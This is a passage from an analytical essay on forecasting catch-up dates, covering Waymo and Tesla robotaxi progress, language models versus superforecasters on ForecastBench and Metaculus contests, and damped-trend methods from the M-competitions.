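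Waymo's data don't show whether further safety gains take more work either. Its injury-crash rate was 82% below its human benchmark after 170 million miles, after 220 million and after 271 million. The lack of change could mean that gains have become harder, but it could also arise because these are cumulative averages and Waymo was moving into new areas at the time. Almost half of its injury crashes were also front-to-rear collisions, and a careful car can't always avoid being hit from behind, so even very safe driving would leave the crash rate above zero.

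### Waymo's own curve

At Waymo, for example, the last stage of development took years. In 2018 it arranged to buy up to 82,000 vehicles, but its cars still struggled with unprotected left turns and merging into heavy traffic. It opened a fully driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in October 2020. By spring 2024 it had only a few hundred cars in service.

Waymo (2023) reported its first million driverless miles in early 2023. The total reached 127 million in September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026) reported more than 300 million in late October 2026. Waymo spent about 14 years on development before reaching the first million miles, then drove the next 300 million in under four years.

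One way to project Tesla's progress is to assume that it will follow Waymo's path. Understanding AI judged that Tesla's FSD in March 2024 was better than Waymo's software of 2018 but worse than that of late 2020. Waymo took 26 months to get from August 2018 to its driverless launch in Phoenix. Adding 26 months to March 2024 gives May 2026, within a few weeks of the day Tesla announced unsupervised rides across the Austin area. The match is partly luck, since Tesla had begun smaller driverless operations months earlier and the two launches differed in scale. Still, the projection was more accurate than Musk's promises of full self-driving by the end of the year, which he had made for about six years in a row.

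Understanding AI also predicted, correctly, that Tesla would have to introduce driverless cars city by city and with remote operators, as Waymo had.

Forecasters have also overestimated Waymo's growth. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* reported that weekly rides had grown 25-fold, from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and projected a million by early 2026 if this growth continued. In September 2026 Infobae still reported just over 500,000. Within a year, the projection was about double the actual figure, probably because a company can add its first few hundred cars much faster, in percentage terms, than its next few thousand.

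### Is there a shortcut?

In August 2026, Waymo argued that newer rivals could not skip the work it had done. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) defends the use of radar and lidar, which measures distance with lasers, alongside cameras and detailed maps. It describes a separate safety system that checks each path the driving software generates and can block it. Waymo considers a purely end-to-end system too hard to inspect. It describes improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone as a "false summit".

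The strongest part of this argument is that some failures appear only when nobody is in the car. In 2023, cars from Waymo and its rival Cruise blocked fire trucks in San Francisco because they stopped and waited when they couldn't determine what to do. A safety driver would have moved the car after a few seconds and might not have counted this as a critical disengagement. A trend in supervised data therefore omits some problems the driverless version will have.

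Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, told Axios (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*) that Waymo tried pure end-to-end systems and found they could not meet its safety standard at its scale. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would also protect its lead.

Tesla, Wayve and Waabi are betting on the opposite view. They are building end-to-end systems that they describe as capable of humanlike reasoning. On this view, a newcomer need not retrace Waymo's path, because a network that has learned to drive in general should cope with a new city without a detailed map or new rules. Tesla's supporters cite Rich Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which argues that general learning methods with enough data and computing power have repeatedly beaten systems built on human insight. Musk has called Waymo's technology "extremely brittle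 to local conditions". Roth adds that a reliable FSD could spread through a software update to cars people already own, whereas Waymo has to build and deploy each robotaxi.

The two approaches are more alike than this suggests. Waymo has replaced many specialised programs with a few large models, and uses one trained with Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes, such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. Tesla has adopted service boundaries and remote operators. Its driverless cars show that cameras and a mostly end-to-end system can work without a driver on slow city routes, but they have not yet driven far enough or fast enough to show that the approach is as safe as Waymo's.

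### Where the race stood in December 2026

Waymo operated in 15 American cities in November, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026) reported that its Bay Area zone covered 350 square miles. Its whole fleet had about 4,000 vehicles. Crashes involving its cars in Los Angeles County tripled in 2025, but its crashes per million miles have fallen every year since 2023.

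The best outside check on Waymo's safety comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the institute found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers, over 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. In Austin, though, Waymo's overall crash rate was 4% higher than the human rate.

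Tesla offered driverless rides in parts of six metropolitan areas in Texas and Florida, and rides with a safety driver in the Bay Area. Its Austin zone reached 690 square miles on 2 December, about 4.6 times the size of Waymo's, according to Teslarati's *Tesla expands Austin Robotaxi geofence to include major suburbs* (2026). A company can cover a large zone with a small service. In June, Tesla had about 50 cars in Austin while Waymo had more than 250, and Tesla's customers sometimes waited over half an hour.

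| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles, October 2026 | Over 300 million | 3.11 million |
| Robotaxis, late 2026 | About 4,000 | Over 1,300 |
| Driverless service | 15 cities | 6 metropolitan areas |
| Austin service area (square miles) | About 150 | 690 |

Tesla and Waymo report crashes under the same federal order, so their crash counts are easier to compare than their disengagements. NHTSA's crash files contain 43 reports for Tesla's robotaxis, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph. According to an estimate quoted on DSHR's Blog, Tesla's robotaxis had 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one per 57,000 miles, with safety monitors on board. Waymo had 797 crashes in six months at about 4 million miles a week, or roughly one per 130,000 miles. Tesla's early rate was probably higher, although 14 crashes are compatible with anything from one per 34,000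 miles to one per 105,000. Tesla has withheld the descriptions of many of its crashes as confidential, so outsiders often cannot tell which were serious mistakes and which were other drivers' fault.

Tesla's driverless mileage has grown very quickly. Teslarati's *Tesla crosses major Unsupervised Self-Driving milestone* reports 380,000 miles in late July and a million on 3 September. UA.News' *Tesla names timeline for unsupervised FSD launch in the US* reports nearly 2 million by the end of September. The total was doubling about every four weeks, and at that rate it would reach 9 or 10 million by 2 December. Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles that day, but Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* notes that it was unclear whether the figure included supervised driving.

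If all those miles were driverless and the doubling continued, Tesla would overtake Waymo's total around the beginning of May 2027. By then, its cars would have to drive about 70 million miles a week. If each car covered roughly 1,000 miles a week, as Waymo's do, Tesla would need about 70,000 robotaxis, more than 50 times as many as it had in early December.

Tesla says customers may be able to add their own cars to its robotaxi network in the second quarter of 2027, though only within its existing zones.

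## What counts as parity: language models against superforecasters

Self-driving companies have few crashes to count, but researchers who compare language models with superforecasters have plenty of data, because a forecasting contest can produce hundreds of scores in a month. However, the superforecasters last took part in 2024, so they and today's models have never answered the same questions.

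### How ForecastBench compares them

Every two weeks, ForecastBench collects models' probabilities for 500 yes-or-no questions. A program generates half of these, called dataset questions, from public data. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a certain world record a month later. The other half, called market questions, come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. One was whether a human would set foot on Mars by 2030. On the main leaderboard, models may use any tools, and for each market question they receive the probability the market gave ten days before forecasts were due.

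The Brier score of a forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Always forecasting 50% gives a score of 0.25.

The human standard dates from July 2024. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, gave 200 questions to superforecasters and to members of the public. The superforecasters' median forecast was more accurate than the best model's forecasts (p < 0.001), while the best models did only about as well as the public's median. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports that 39 superforecasters took part and forecast only once.

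Newer models answer newer questions, which may be harder or easier, so ForecastBench adjusts each Brier score for difficulty. For a market question, the difficulty is the Brier score of the market price on the day forecasts are due. If the market gave 60% and the event happened, the market scored 0.16. A forecaster who gave 70% scored 0.09, which is 0.07 better than the market. Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates each question's difficulty and each forecaster's accuracy together.

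This adjustment allows comparisons between forecasters who answered none of the same questions, but only indirectly. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, had no questions in common with the superforecasters, and Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that they had to extrapolate its standing through a chain of other models.

### The projections

In October 2025 the superforecasters scored 0.081 and GPT-4.5, the best model, scored 0.101, where lower is better. The best models' scores were improving by about 0.016 a year. A line fitted to those scores reached the superforecasters' 0.081 in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

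The basic catch-up formula gives an earlier date than the published projection of November 2026. Dividing the gap of 0.020 by the yearly improvement of 0.016 gives 15 months, or May 2026, counting from GPT-4.5's release. The dates differ because the formula starts from GPT-4.5's actual score, while the projection starts from the trend line. For the line to reach 0.081 in November 2026, it must have been at about 0.109 when GPT-4.5 came out, so that model was roughly six months ahead of the trend.

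Bastani and colleagues also projected parity in June 2026 on dataset questions and in March 2026 on market questions. Both dates can be earlier than the overall one because the overall score averages a single model's results on the two types, and different models led on each, o3 on dataset questions and GPT-4.5 on market questions. Different models could therefore match the superforecasters on each type before any one model matched them on both.

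*LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) again projected parity in November 2026. The gap had narrowed to 0.017, but the best model's score had barely changed, at 0.102. The superforecasters' score had risen from 0.081 to about 0.085, even though their forecasts were 18 months old, presumably because more questions had resolved and ForecastBench had revised its difficulty estimates. These revisions also affect models' scores, so comparing scores published on different dates can be misleading.

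By spring 2026, ForecastBench reportedly projected parity in June 2027. In March it had switched its main score to the Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is the Brier score. Always answering 50% scores 50, and perfect foresight scores 100. With a line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5, the switch delays projected parity by only about two months, so something else probably caused most of the seven-month delay.

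Metaculus (2026), another forecasting organisation, had projected a similar date in February, with AI passing its professional forecasters by mid-2027. People surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute expected it to take longer. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives their median predictions for when AI would beat the benchmark's human score: 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public.

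### What happened in 2026

AI systems matched the superforecasters on dataset questions in May, one month before the projected date. On 16 July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. The best came from Cassi AI, a forecasting company, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind.

| Questions | Projected in October 2025 (95% interval) | Projected in January 2026 | Outcome |
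|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | June 2026 (November 2025 to April 2027) | June 2026 | Level in May 2026 |
| Market | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | August 2026 | AI first ahead on 29 June 2026 |
| Overall | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | November 2026 | No significant difference in July 2026 |

Systems appear on the leaderboard later than they make their forecasts, because ForecastBench waits 50 days before listing a new entry so that enough questions have resolved. Cassi's entry is labelled 10 May 2026, and it passed the superforecasters on market questions exactly 50 days later. If we date parity by when the system existed, as the October trend line did for models, parity came in May rather than July.

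The institute cautioned that the comparison with people from 2024 becomes less reliable every month, that results may shift as more questions resolve, and that many of the confidence intervals overlap. It concluded that the evidence favoured parity over outperformance.

In September the superforecasters were still just ahead, with a score of 68.9 on the Brier Index against 68.8 for the best AI system, according to Harford in *الذكاء الاصطناعي يستطيع توقّع المستقبل.. فهل نتركه يفعل ذلك؟*. On the Brier scale that difference is roughly 0.0006, down from 0.020 eleven months earlier. The institute had planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, but the results do not appear to be out yet.

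### Good Judgment's objections

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputed the announcement eight days later in *Not So Fast*. Its first objection is that AI systems improve every few months, while the human baseline stays fixed at the superforecasters' score from one exercise in 2024. The institute agrees that this is a weakness, which is why it planned a new round. But Good Judgment thinks the results of another one-off exercise would also go out of date, and wants a continuing contest in which people can update their forecasts.

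A frozen baseline is still useful for the narrower question of whether models now forecast as well as superforecasters did in 2024. It can also put the models at a disadvantage. ForecastBench scores market forecasts against the market price, so if prices have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because AI systems now trade on prediction markets, today's models face a harder standard than the superforecasters did.

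Good Judgment's second objection is that the superforecasters worked largely alone. They normally discuss questions in teams, and research from the Good Judgment Project found that teams consistently beat individuals. But ForecastBench uses the median of all the superforecasters' answers, which is usually more accurate than a typical individual's answer. A commenter on the October post by Bastani and colleagues argued that comparing one model with the median of a crowd was unfair to the model. The best AI systems have since started combining forecasts too. Cassi draws on several models, and xAI's January entry averaged eight forecasts from one model.

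The third objection concerns the questions. Dataset questions reward looking up data and calculating base rates, which models do quickly and well. The institute agrees and regards market questions as in some ways the better test of human-like skill. But Good Judgment notes that some market questions are just as easy to answer from a database, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Dominus adds that half of market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so their outcomes already seem nearly certain.

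Good Judgment also suspects that leading systems copy market prices. The institute had itself reported in October 2025 that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown, and that 26 of its 122 forecasts matched the price exactly. The March 2026 date for market questions was therefore partly a projection of how well models could copy those prices, and a system that only copies the market can equal it but never beat it.

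Dominus tested this by comparing ForecastBench's entries with a baseline that always submits the price shown. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the baseline. The benchmark's own test models had a median score of 51.5 on market questions without the price and 68.1 with it, so most of these models' skill on market questions came from the price. Submitting it unchanged would have scored 70.9.

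This doesn't explain how the best system caught up, because the superforecasters also saw the prices and at least some used them. In August they scored 75.6 on market questions and Cassi's system scored 76.6. Even someone who copied the more recent price from the day forecasts were due would have scored 72.3, so the superforecasters and Cassi's system both appear to have improved on the price.

Cassi still relies partly on the market. When its forecast differs greatly from the price, a language model reviews the forecast and may adjust it. In January, this step improved Cassi's Brier score by nearly 0.01, more than half of the remaining gap to the superforecasters. If that figure is for the overall score, the improvement on market questions alone was nearly 0.02, about as large as Cassi's whole advantage over the market in August. Cassi's score may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy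 on questions that no market covers, which are the ones many clients would pay to have forecast.

Good Judgment cites a *Financial Times* test on American interest-rate decisions as evidence of this weakness. The AI system relied heavily on market prices and did as well as the market, while superforecasters did better. Before the September 2025 decision, superforecasters kept their probability of a cut at 100%, while the market's was in the low 90s. But the Federal Reserve makes only eight scheduled decisions a year and the test started in November 2024, so the test covers too few decisions to show much about forecasting in general.

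Finally, ForecastBench tests many systems, and some will do well by luck. If ten equally good systems had independent errors as large as Cassi's, the best would look about 0.014 Brier points better than it was on market questions. The actual effect is probably smaller, because systems answer many of the same questions and their errors aren't fully independent. Cassi's result also isn't isolated, since 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters in July on an early leaderboard for dataset questions.

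### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

The institute's announcement is based on one-sided significance tests. The null hypothesis is that a system is as accurate as the superforecasters, and a small p-value would be evidence that it is worse. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for xAI's two entries, and 0.14 for Google DeepMind's system. If the DeepMind system were as accurate as the superforecasters, chance would produce a result at least this unfavourable to it about 14% of the time.

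None of these values is low enough to reject equality at the usual 5% level. That could be because there is no difference or because the data are too noisy to detect one. On ten questions, almost any competent model would be statistically indistinguishable from a superforecaster, so treating "indistinguishable" as parity makes parity easier to reach with less data.

Dominus's figures give a rough idea of the noise on market questions. The superforecasters beat the market by 0.017 Brier points, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.035, based on only 57 resolved questions. Cassi beat it by 0.022, with an interval from 0.006 to 0.040. If the errors are independent, Cassi's lead of 0.005 could be off by about 0.024 in either direction. The superforecasters might be better by 0.02, which is as large as the overall gap in October 2025, or Cassi might be better by almost 0.03.

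An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. Before seeing the results, the researchers must choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two tests, one to rule out that the system is worse by more than the margin and one to rule out that it is better by more than the margin. If both tests succeed at the 5% level, the system and the superforecasters are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as requiring the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference to lie inside the margin.

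If the margin is 0.005 Brier points, or about four months of progress at the October rate, no result could pass, because the noise in Dominus's figures makes the 90% interval extend 0.020 on each side of the estimate. For two equally accurate forecasters to have an 80% chance of passing, both would need to answer about fifty times as many market questions. Doubling the margin to 0.01 reduces that to about thirteen times.

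Comparing people and models would take fewer questions if both answered the same ones, because a surprising outcome usually worsens both scores and much of its effect cancels out. A new superforecaster round would allow this.

### A live contest between bots and professionals

In Metaculus's FutureEval contest, a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best bots forecast the same questions at the same time. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. In spring 2026 the two teams had 99 questions in common. A score of zero means the teams were equally accurate, and a negative score means the professionals did better.

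The table gives the bot team's scores from Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* and Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, along with a straight line fitted to the first four scores. The interval for summer 2026 is an estimate based on Wilson's p-value.

| Season | Bots' score | 95% interval | Line through first four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 | −9 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 | −13 |
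| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 | −16 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 | −20 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 | −30 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 | −35 |

In the first four seasons, the bots fell behind by about 3.5 points a quarter, but within a year of mid-2025 they had almost caught up. A forecaster who extended the early trend in mid-2025 would have concluded that they would never catch up.

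The four scores were too noisy to support that conclusion. Given their confidence intervals, the true trend could have been anything from a loss of 7.8 points a quarter to a gain of 0.8. Metaculus saw no clear trend. But even a gain of 0.8 points a quarter would have delayed parity until about 2029, so the uncertainty in the slope doesn't fully explain the miss. The bots must have improved much faster after mid-2025 than before.

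The summer score is closer to zero than the spring score, but it is weaker evidence of equality because its interval is wider. With a margin of 5 points, the spring result would pass an equivalence test, since its 90% interval runs from about −4.3 to 1.8. The summer result would narrowly fail, with a 90% interval from about −5.6 to 5.0. Metaculus did not set a margin in advance, so these tests are only illustrations.

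Other ways of comparing the same forecasts favour the professionals. In spring they beat the bots on 64% of questions, but the average was close because many of the bots' wins were larger. When Metaculus ranked everyone individually, professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer, including the first four. The bots were therefore closer to parity as a team than as individuals. But adding more bots made the team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08 in summer.

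AI systems have done better in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament with hundreds of entrants. On 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winner, estimated he spent less than 150 hours on it. His system beat those of four startups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

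The cup is weaker evidence about superforecasters than FutureEval, because its entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, by a forecaster who works with one of the AI companies, compares such results to exhibition matches. The cup also lasts only four months, so, like most of the evidence so far, it doesn't test forecasts several years ahead.

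### How good the ForecastBench projection was

The October projection of November 2026 was four months too late if parity means the July announcement, or six months too late if it means the date of Cassi's entry. If the best system must score at least as high as the superforecasters, parity had not quite arrived in September. The projection did well by any of these definitions. The later projection of June 2027 did worse, even though it used more data.

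In their October post, Bastani and colleagues compared their projected date with predictions by two commentators. Nate Silver predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, and Tyler Cowen predicted one to two. Cowen was also right if ForecastBench is a fair test, but his range spanned a year, whereas they used the trend line to project a specific month.

The projection was right partly because of better tools, which it did not account for. The models in the October data had simple prompts and no access to news, while the systems that caught up searched the web, and the leading one combined several models. Metaculus' *FutureEval* estimates that good software around a model is worth about nine months of model progress. Moving the October projection nine months earlier to allow for such tools gives February 2026, three months before a system reached parity.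 On this rough calculation, the underlying models improved somewhat more slowly than the line implied, and better tools more than made up for it.

The projection may still prove accurate for models without special tools. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* put them about six months behind the specialised systems and predicted that they would match top humans by the end of 2026. Harford's figures suggest a much larger gap, because ordinary models scored just over 61 in September, below the public's 62.8. But if those models didn't see market prices, that could account for nearly all of the roughly 8 points between them and the best system. Dominus found that seeing the price adds about 16 points on market questions, or 8 points to the overall score.

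A straight line suited this forecast because it didn't have to extend far beyond the data. The gap was only about 15 months of progress, and the data covered more than two years. Over such a short distance, the choice of scale also matters little. A line through the scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 gives parity in June 2026 on the Brier scale and in August on the Brier Index. If the Brier score instead falls by a constant percentage each year, parity comes in October.

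The frozen baseline that Good Judgment criticises also made the date of parity easier to predict. The superforecasters made no new forecasts after 2024, so nobody had to estimate how fast they were improving, although ForecastBench's recalculations still shifted their published score. In FutureEval, the professionals could improve or change their methods every season. Each season had about a hundred shared questions, so the margin of error was often as large as the gap.

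## Which ways of projecting have worked when tested

The ForecastBench projection succeeded, but a single success could have been luck. Forecasting researchers have run much larger tests, and the best known are the M-competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began. The organisers hold back the end of each data series, entrants forecast it from the rest, and the organisers average the errors over all the series.

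The first competition, in 1982, used 1,001 series, mostly company sales, industry sales and national economic statistics. Straight-line methods typically overshot when they forecast far ahead. Gardner and McKenzie (1985), in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*, proposed a damped trend, in which each future step is smaller than the last.

### How damping works

The forecast for m periods ahead is

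current level + (φ + φ² + … + φ^m) × current trend

where φ, the damping factor, usually lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the forecast is a straight line, and at 0 it is flat. For anything in between, the sum in brackets can never exceed φ/(1 − φ), which is 9 when φ is 0.9.

Suppose a gap of 20 points is closing by 2 points a period. A straight-line projection has it closing in ten periods. If the trend is damped by a factor of 0.9 each period, the gap shrinks by 1.8 points in the next period, 1.62 in the one after, and so on, up to a total of 18. After ten periods 8.3 points remain, and the last 2 points never close.

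| Damping factor | Periods until the gap closes |
|---|---|
| 1 (straight line) | 10 |
| 0.95 | 15 |
| 0.92 | 24 |
| 0.91 | 48 |
| 0.90 | Never |

Eight or ten readings are too few to distinguish a damping factor of 0.90 from one of 0.92, so damping makes a catch-up date even less certain than the slopes do.

Gardner (2015), in *Conservative forecasting with the damped trend*, relates the damping factor φ to how long trends last. If trends last for a while and then restart with a new slope, the average trend lasts φ/(1 − φ) periods. A factor of 0.9 therefore means an average of nine months with monthly data and nine years with annual data.

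Forecasters can also damp a growth rate, which suits quantities that grow exponentially. *Exponential smoothing* (Gardner, 2005) describes this version. If something has been doubling every period and the damping factor is 0.9, the forecast allows at most nine more doublings. That is still a 512-fold increase, so a damped forecast can still predict a large increase.

### What the competitions found

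Gardner and McKenzie tested damped and straight-line trends on the 1,001 series, estimating the damping factor for each series from its data. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the actual value.

| Periods ahead | Damped trend | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.3% | 8.7% |
| 6 | 17.9% | 19.7% |
| 12 | 16.7% | 19.9% |
| 18 | 21.7% | 24.8% |
| All | 16.2% | 18.1% |

Errors are lower at 12 periods than at 6 because only monthly series extend that far. Damping hardly mattered one period ahead and helped more at longer range. It lowered the median error only from 8.8% to 8.4%, so it made little difference to a typical series and helped mainly by preventing large misses.

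How the trend was fitted mattered more than whether it was damped. The straight-line method in the original competition had an average error of 22.9%, and Gardner and McKenzie cut this to 18.1% just by choosing better starting values. At 18 periods ahead, the error fell from 48.3% to 24.8%.

Damping did not help where trends were strong. In a sample of 111 series, most of the yearly ones had a strong trend. The fitting procedure damped only about a fifth of these, and its forecasts were about as accurate as a straight line. A commercial system that damped every series usually forecast well but made some extremely large errors.

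Gardner and McKenzie (2009), in *Why the damped trend works*, found that the best fit included damping in 84% of the third competition's 3,003 series, or 70% with a different way of choosing starting values. According to Gardner's 2015 article, the damping left almost no trend in about half of the damped series. The most accurate method in that competition was equivalent to halving the slope of the fitted line. For the 20-point gap, this would double the wait to 20 periods.

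The fourth competition had 100,000 series. *The M4 Competition* reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of several forecasts. *Some forecasting principles from the M4 competition* (Castle, Doornik and Hendry, 2019) also recommends averaging forecasts and damping trends, and advises forecasters to update their estimates when new data arrive, especially after a forecast fails. It found that using logarithms was best for about 97% of the yearly series and a higher share of the other series. Damping a trend on a logarithmic scale means damping a growth rate.

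These results are a good reason to distrust straight-line forecasts many periods ahead. They are weaker evidence about AI, because few sales figures or economic statistics have grown as fast as AI capabilities. Gardner warns that damping may make forecasts too low for strongly trending series.

### Where damping would have failed in AI

Damping would have made several of the AI forecasts in earlier sections worse. METR's original trend predicted less than a third of Claude Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon, and any damping would have lowered the forecast further. On ForecastBench, the basic catch-up formula predicted parity 15 months after GPT-4.5, which was about right. With a damping factor of 0.9 a quarter, it would have predicted 23 months.

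Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 shows how hard it is to correct a trend by judgment. METR's long-run trend gave a time horizon of just under 20 hours, which she raised in January to 24, with an 80th percentile of 40. Damping the long-run growth rate by 0.9 per doubling would have lowered the forecast to about 16 hours, but a model had probably passed that level by May.

She abandoned that forecast in March, in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), mainly because Opus 4.6 had solved, at least once, 14 of the 19 software tasks in METR's suite that would take people more than eight hours. Agents had also completed some precisely specified projects that would take a person weeks or months, such as writing a C compiler. She no longer found it plausible that, after ten more months of such progress, agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks.

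She also argued that long tasks may not be much harder than medium ones. Debugging a single error is hard to divide among several people, but a project of several months usually consists of smaller pieces. An agent that can reliably do two weeks of work might make progress on projects of almost any size, if other agents divide the work and keep good records. She doubted this would work completely, because dividing a large project well is itself a long task.

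Her new guess was more than 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. Reaching 100 hours from 12 in February requires doubling about every three and a half months, which is between METR's estimates for the periods since 2023 and since 2024.

Most of the January error came from the choice of slope. Extending METR's trend since 2023 to the end of the year gives about 26 hours on its older task set and about 40 on the newer one. Cotra's central forecast was close to the lower figure, and her 80th percentile matched the higher one. Gardner warned in a 2015 article against pulling a recent trend back towards the long-run one, because every lasting change begins as a short-term departure.

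Checking the forecast against a second scale would also have helped. On the same day, Cotra forecast that the top ECI score would rise from 154 to 169, roughly in line with its recent growth of 15.5 points a year. At about 5 points per doubling of task length, a 15-point rise means three doublings, which would bring task length to about 39 hours. Her two forecasts therefore implied quite different amounts of progress. The ECI forecast has held up better, since it is close to Epoch AI's September projection of 168 for mid-November.

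Damping would have helped in other cases. Open models' lag behind closed ones stopped shrinking soon after people projected that it would fall to zero, and Waymo's weekly rides reached only about half of the projected million. The gap between women's and men's marathon times also stopped narrowing.

Damping failed above on trends in how fast the best AI systems improve, either on their own or against a fixed human score. Two of the three cases where it would have helped involved the gap between two competitors that were both improving. Such trends plausibly fade more often, because copying slows as the gap shrinks. But people noticed these few cases because the forecasts were striking, so the cases only weakly support damping the gap more than the leader's own progress.

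### Scored forecasts by people

Few forecasts about AI have both a clear question and a known answer. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check whether events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time.

One of the larger records of forecasting accuracy comes from a 2022 tournament of 169 superforecasters and subject experts. By mid-2025, 38 of its short-term questions had answers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the two groups were equally accurate overall and substantially more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology, so general pessimism about technology can't explain both errors.

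People who follow AI closely have also guessed too high. In December 2024 Cotra made forecasts for the end of 2025, and when she later reviewed them on Planned Obsolescence, she found she had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. The exception was FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, where the best score jumped from about 2% to 24% a week after her forecast.

Her largest error was about revenue. She expected the annualised revenue of the leading AI companies to rise from $4.5 billion to $17 billion, but it reached $30.5 billion. Her starting figure may explain part of the error. A friend of hers put revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, and multiplying that by her growth factor gives roughly $24 billion.

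Long-range forecasts can't be checked yet, but their revisions are informative. Between July and November 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, delayed his median for AI that outperforms top human experts from 2033 to 2035. The group also forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028, three months after the group published its forecasting model. Lifland moved his earlier by a similar amount. A later update moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

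It is a good sign when a forecast is revised in both directions. If every revision makes the date earlier, forecasters can expect the next one to do the same and should adjust for it now. Surveys of AI researchers look worse by this standard. Sarma and colleagues report that the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart, and that forecasts made by other methods have mostly moved earlier too. Even when revisions go both ways, a median that moves by more than a year in a single quarter is a poor basis for a plan that depends on a particular year.

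### Why people guess too low

Psychologists have found that people underestimate exponential growth even when they can see the data. *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (Cordes, Foltice and Langer, 2019) defines exponential growth bias as the tendency to treat such growth as closer to linear than it is.

In classic experiments from 1975, Wagenaar and Sagaria asked people to continue an exponential series by intuition. *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data* summarises the result with a simple model, in which people continue the series exponentially but typically use less than a fifth of the true exponent. If a quantity doubles every year, someone who uses a fifth of the exponent expects it to grow by 15% a year, and so to double in five years, when it actually grows 32-fold. As the title indicates, showing people more of the series doesn't help.

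The bias also affects how people see the past. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, participants estimated the number of coronavirus cases on each of five days that had just passed in March 2020. Their average estimates formed almost a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth over the period by about 46%.

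The way a chart presents data greatly affects how accurately people extend a trend. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* reports that 122 people who extended epidemic curves guessed far too low when the vertical axis was linear, but came near the right values when it was logarithmic. *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* found that people did much better with falling series than rising ones, and about a quarter of them extended falling series of numbers correctly. A chart of an AI system's falling error rate may therefore mislead readers less than a chart of its rising number of tasks per failure.

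This bias explains part of the appeal of straight lines. A straight line on an ordinary chart looks like a neutral continuation of the data, but it assumes that percentage growth will slow down. Assuming a slowdown without noticing it is a mistake, though low guesses aren't always wrong. Exponential growth eventually ends, and damping does well in the competitions because many trends fade.

### A procedure for catch-up projections

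The steps below combine these results with the problems from earlier sections.

1. Fix the parity test before looking at the trends. A forecaster who chooses the test afterwards can choose the date as well.

2. Plot both systems on at least two scales, one of them logarithmic. If the dates differ by years, the result depends mainly on the scale, and readers need to know that.

3. Estimate the leader's rate and the follower's rate separately. A gap can shrink because the follower sped up or because the leader paused, and these have different implications for next year.

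4. Mark known breaks, such as a new architecture or a revised test, before fitting anything. Otherwise a single jump can look like steady progress.

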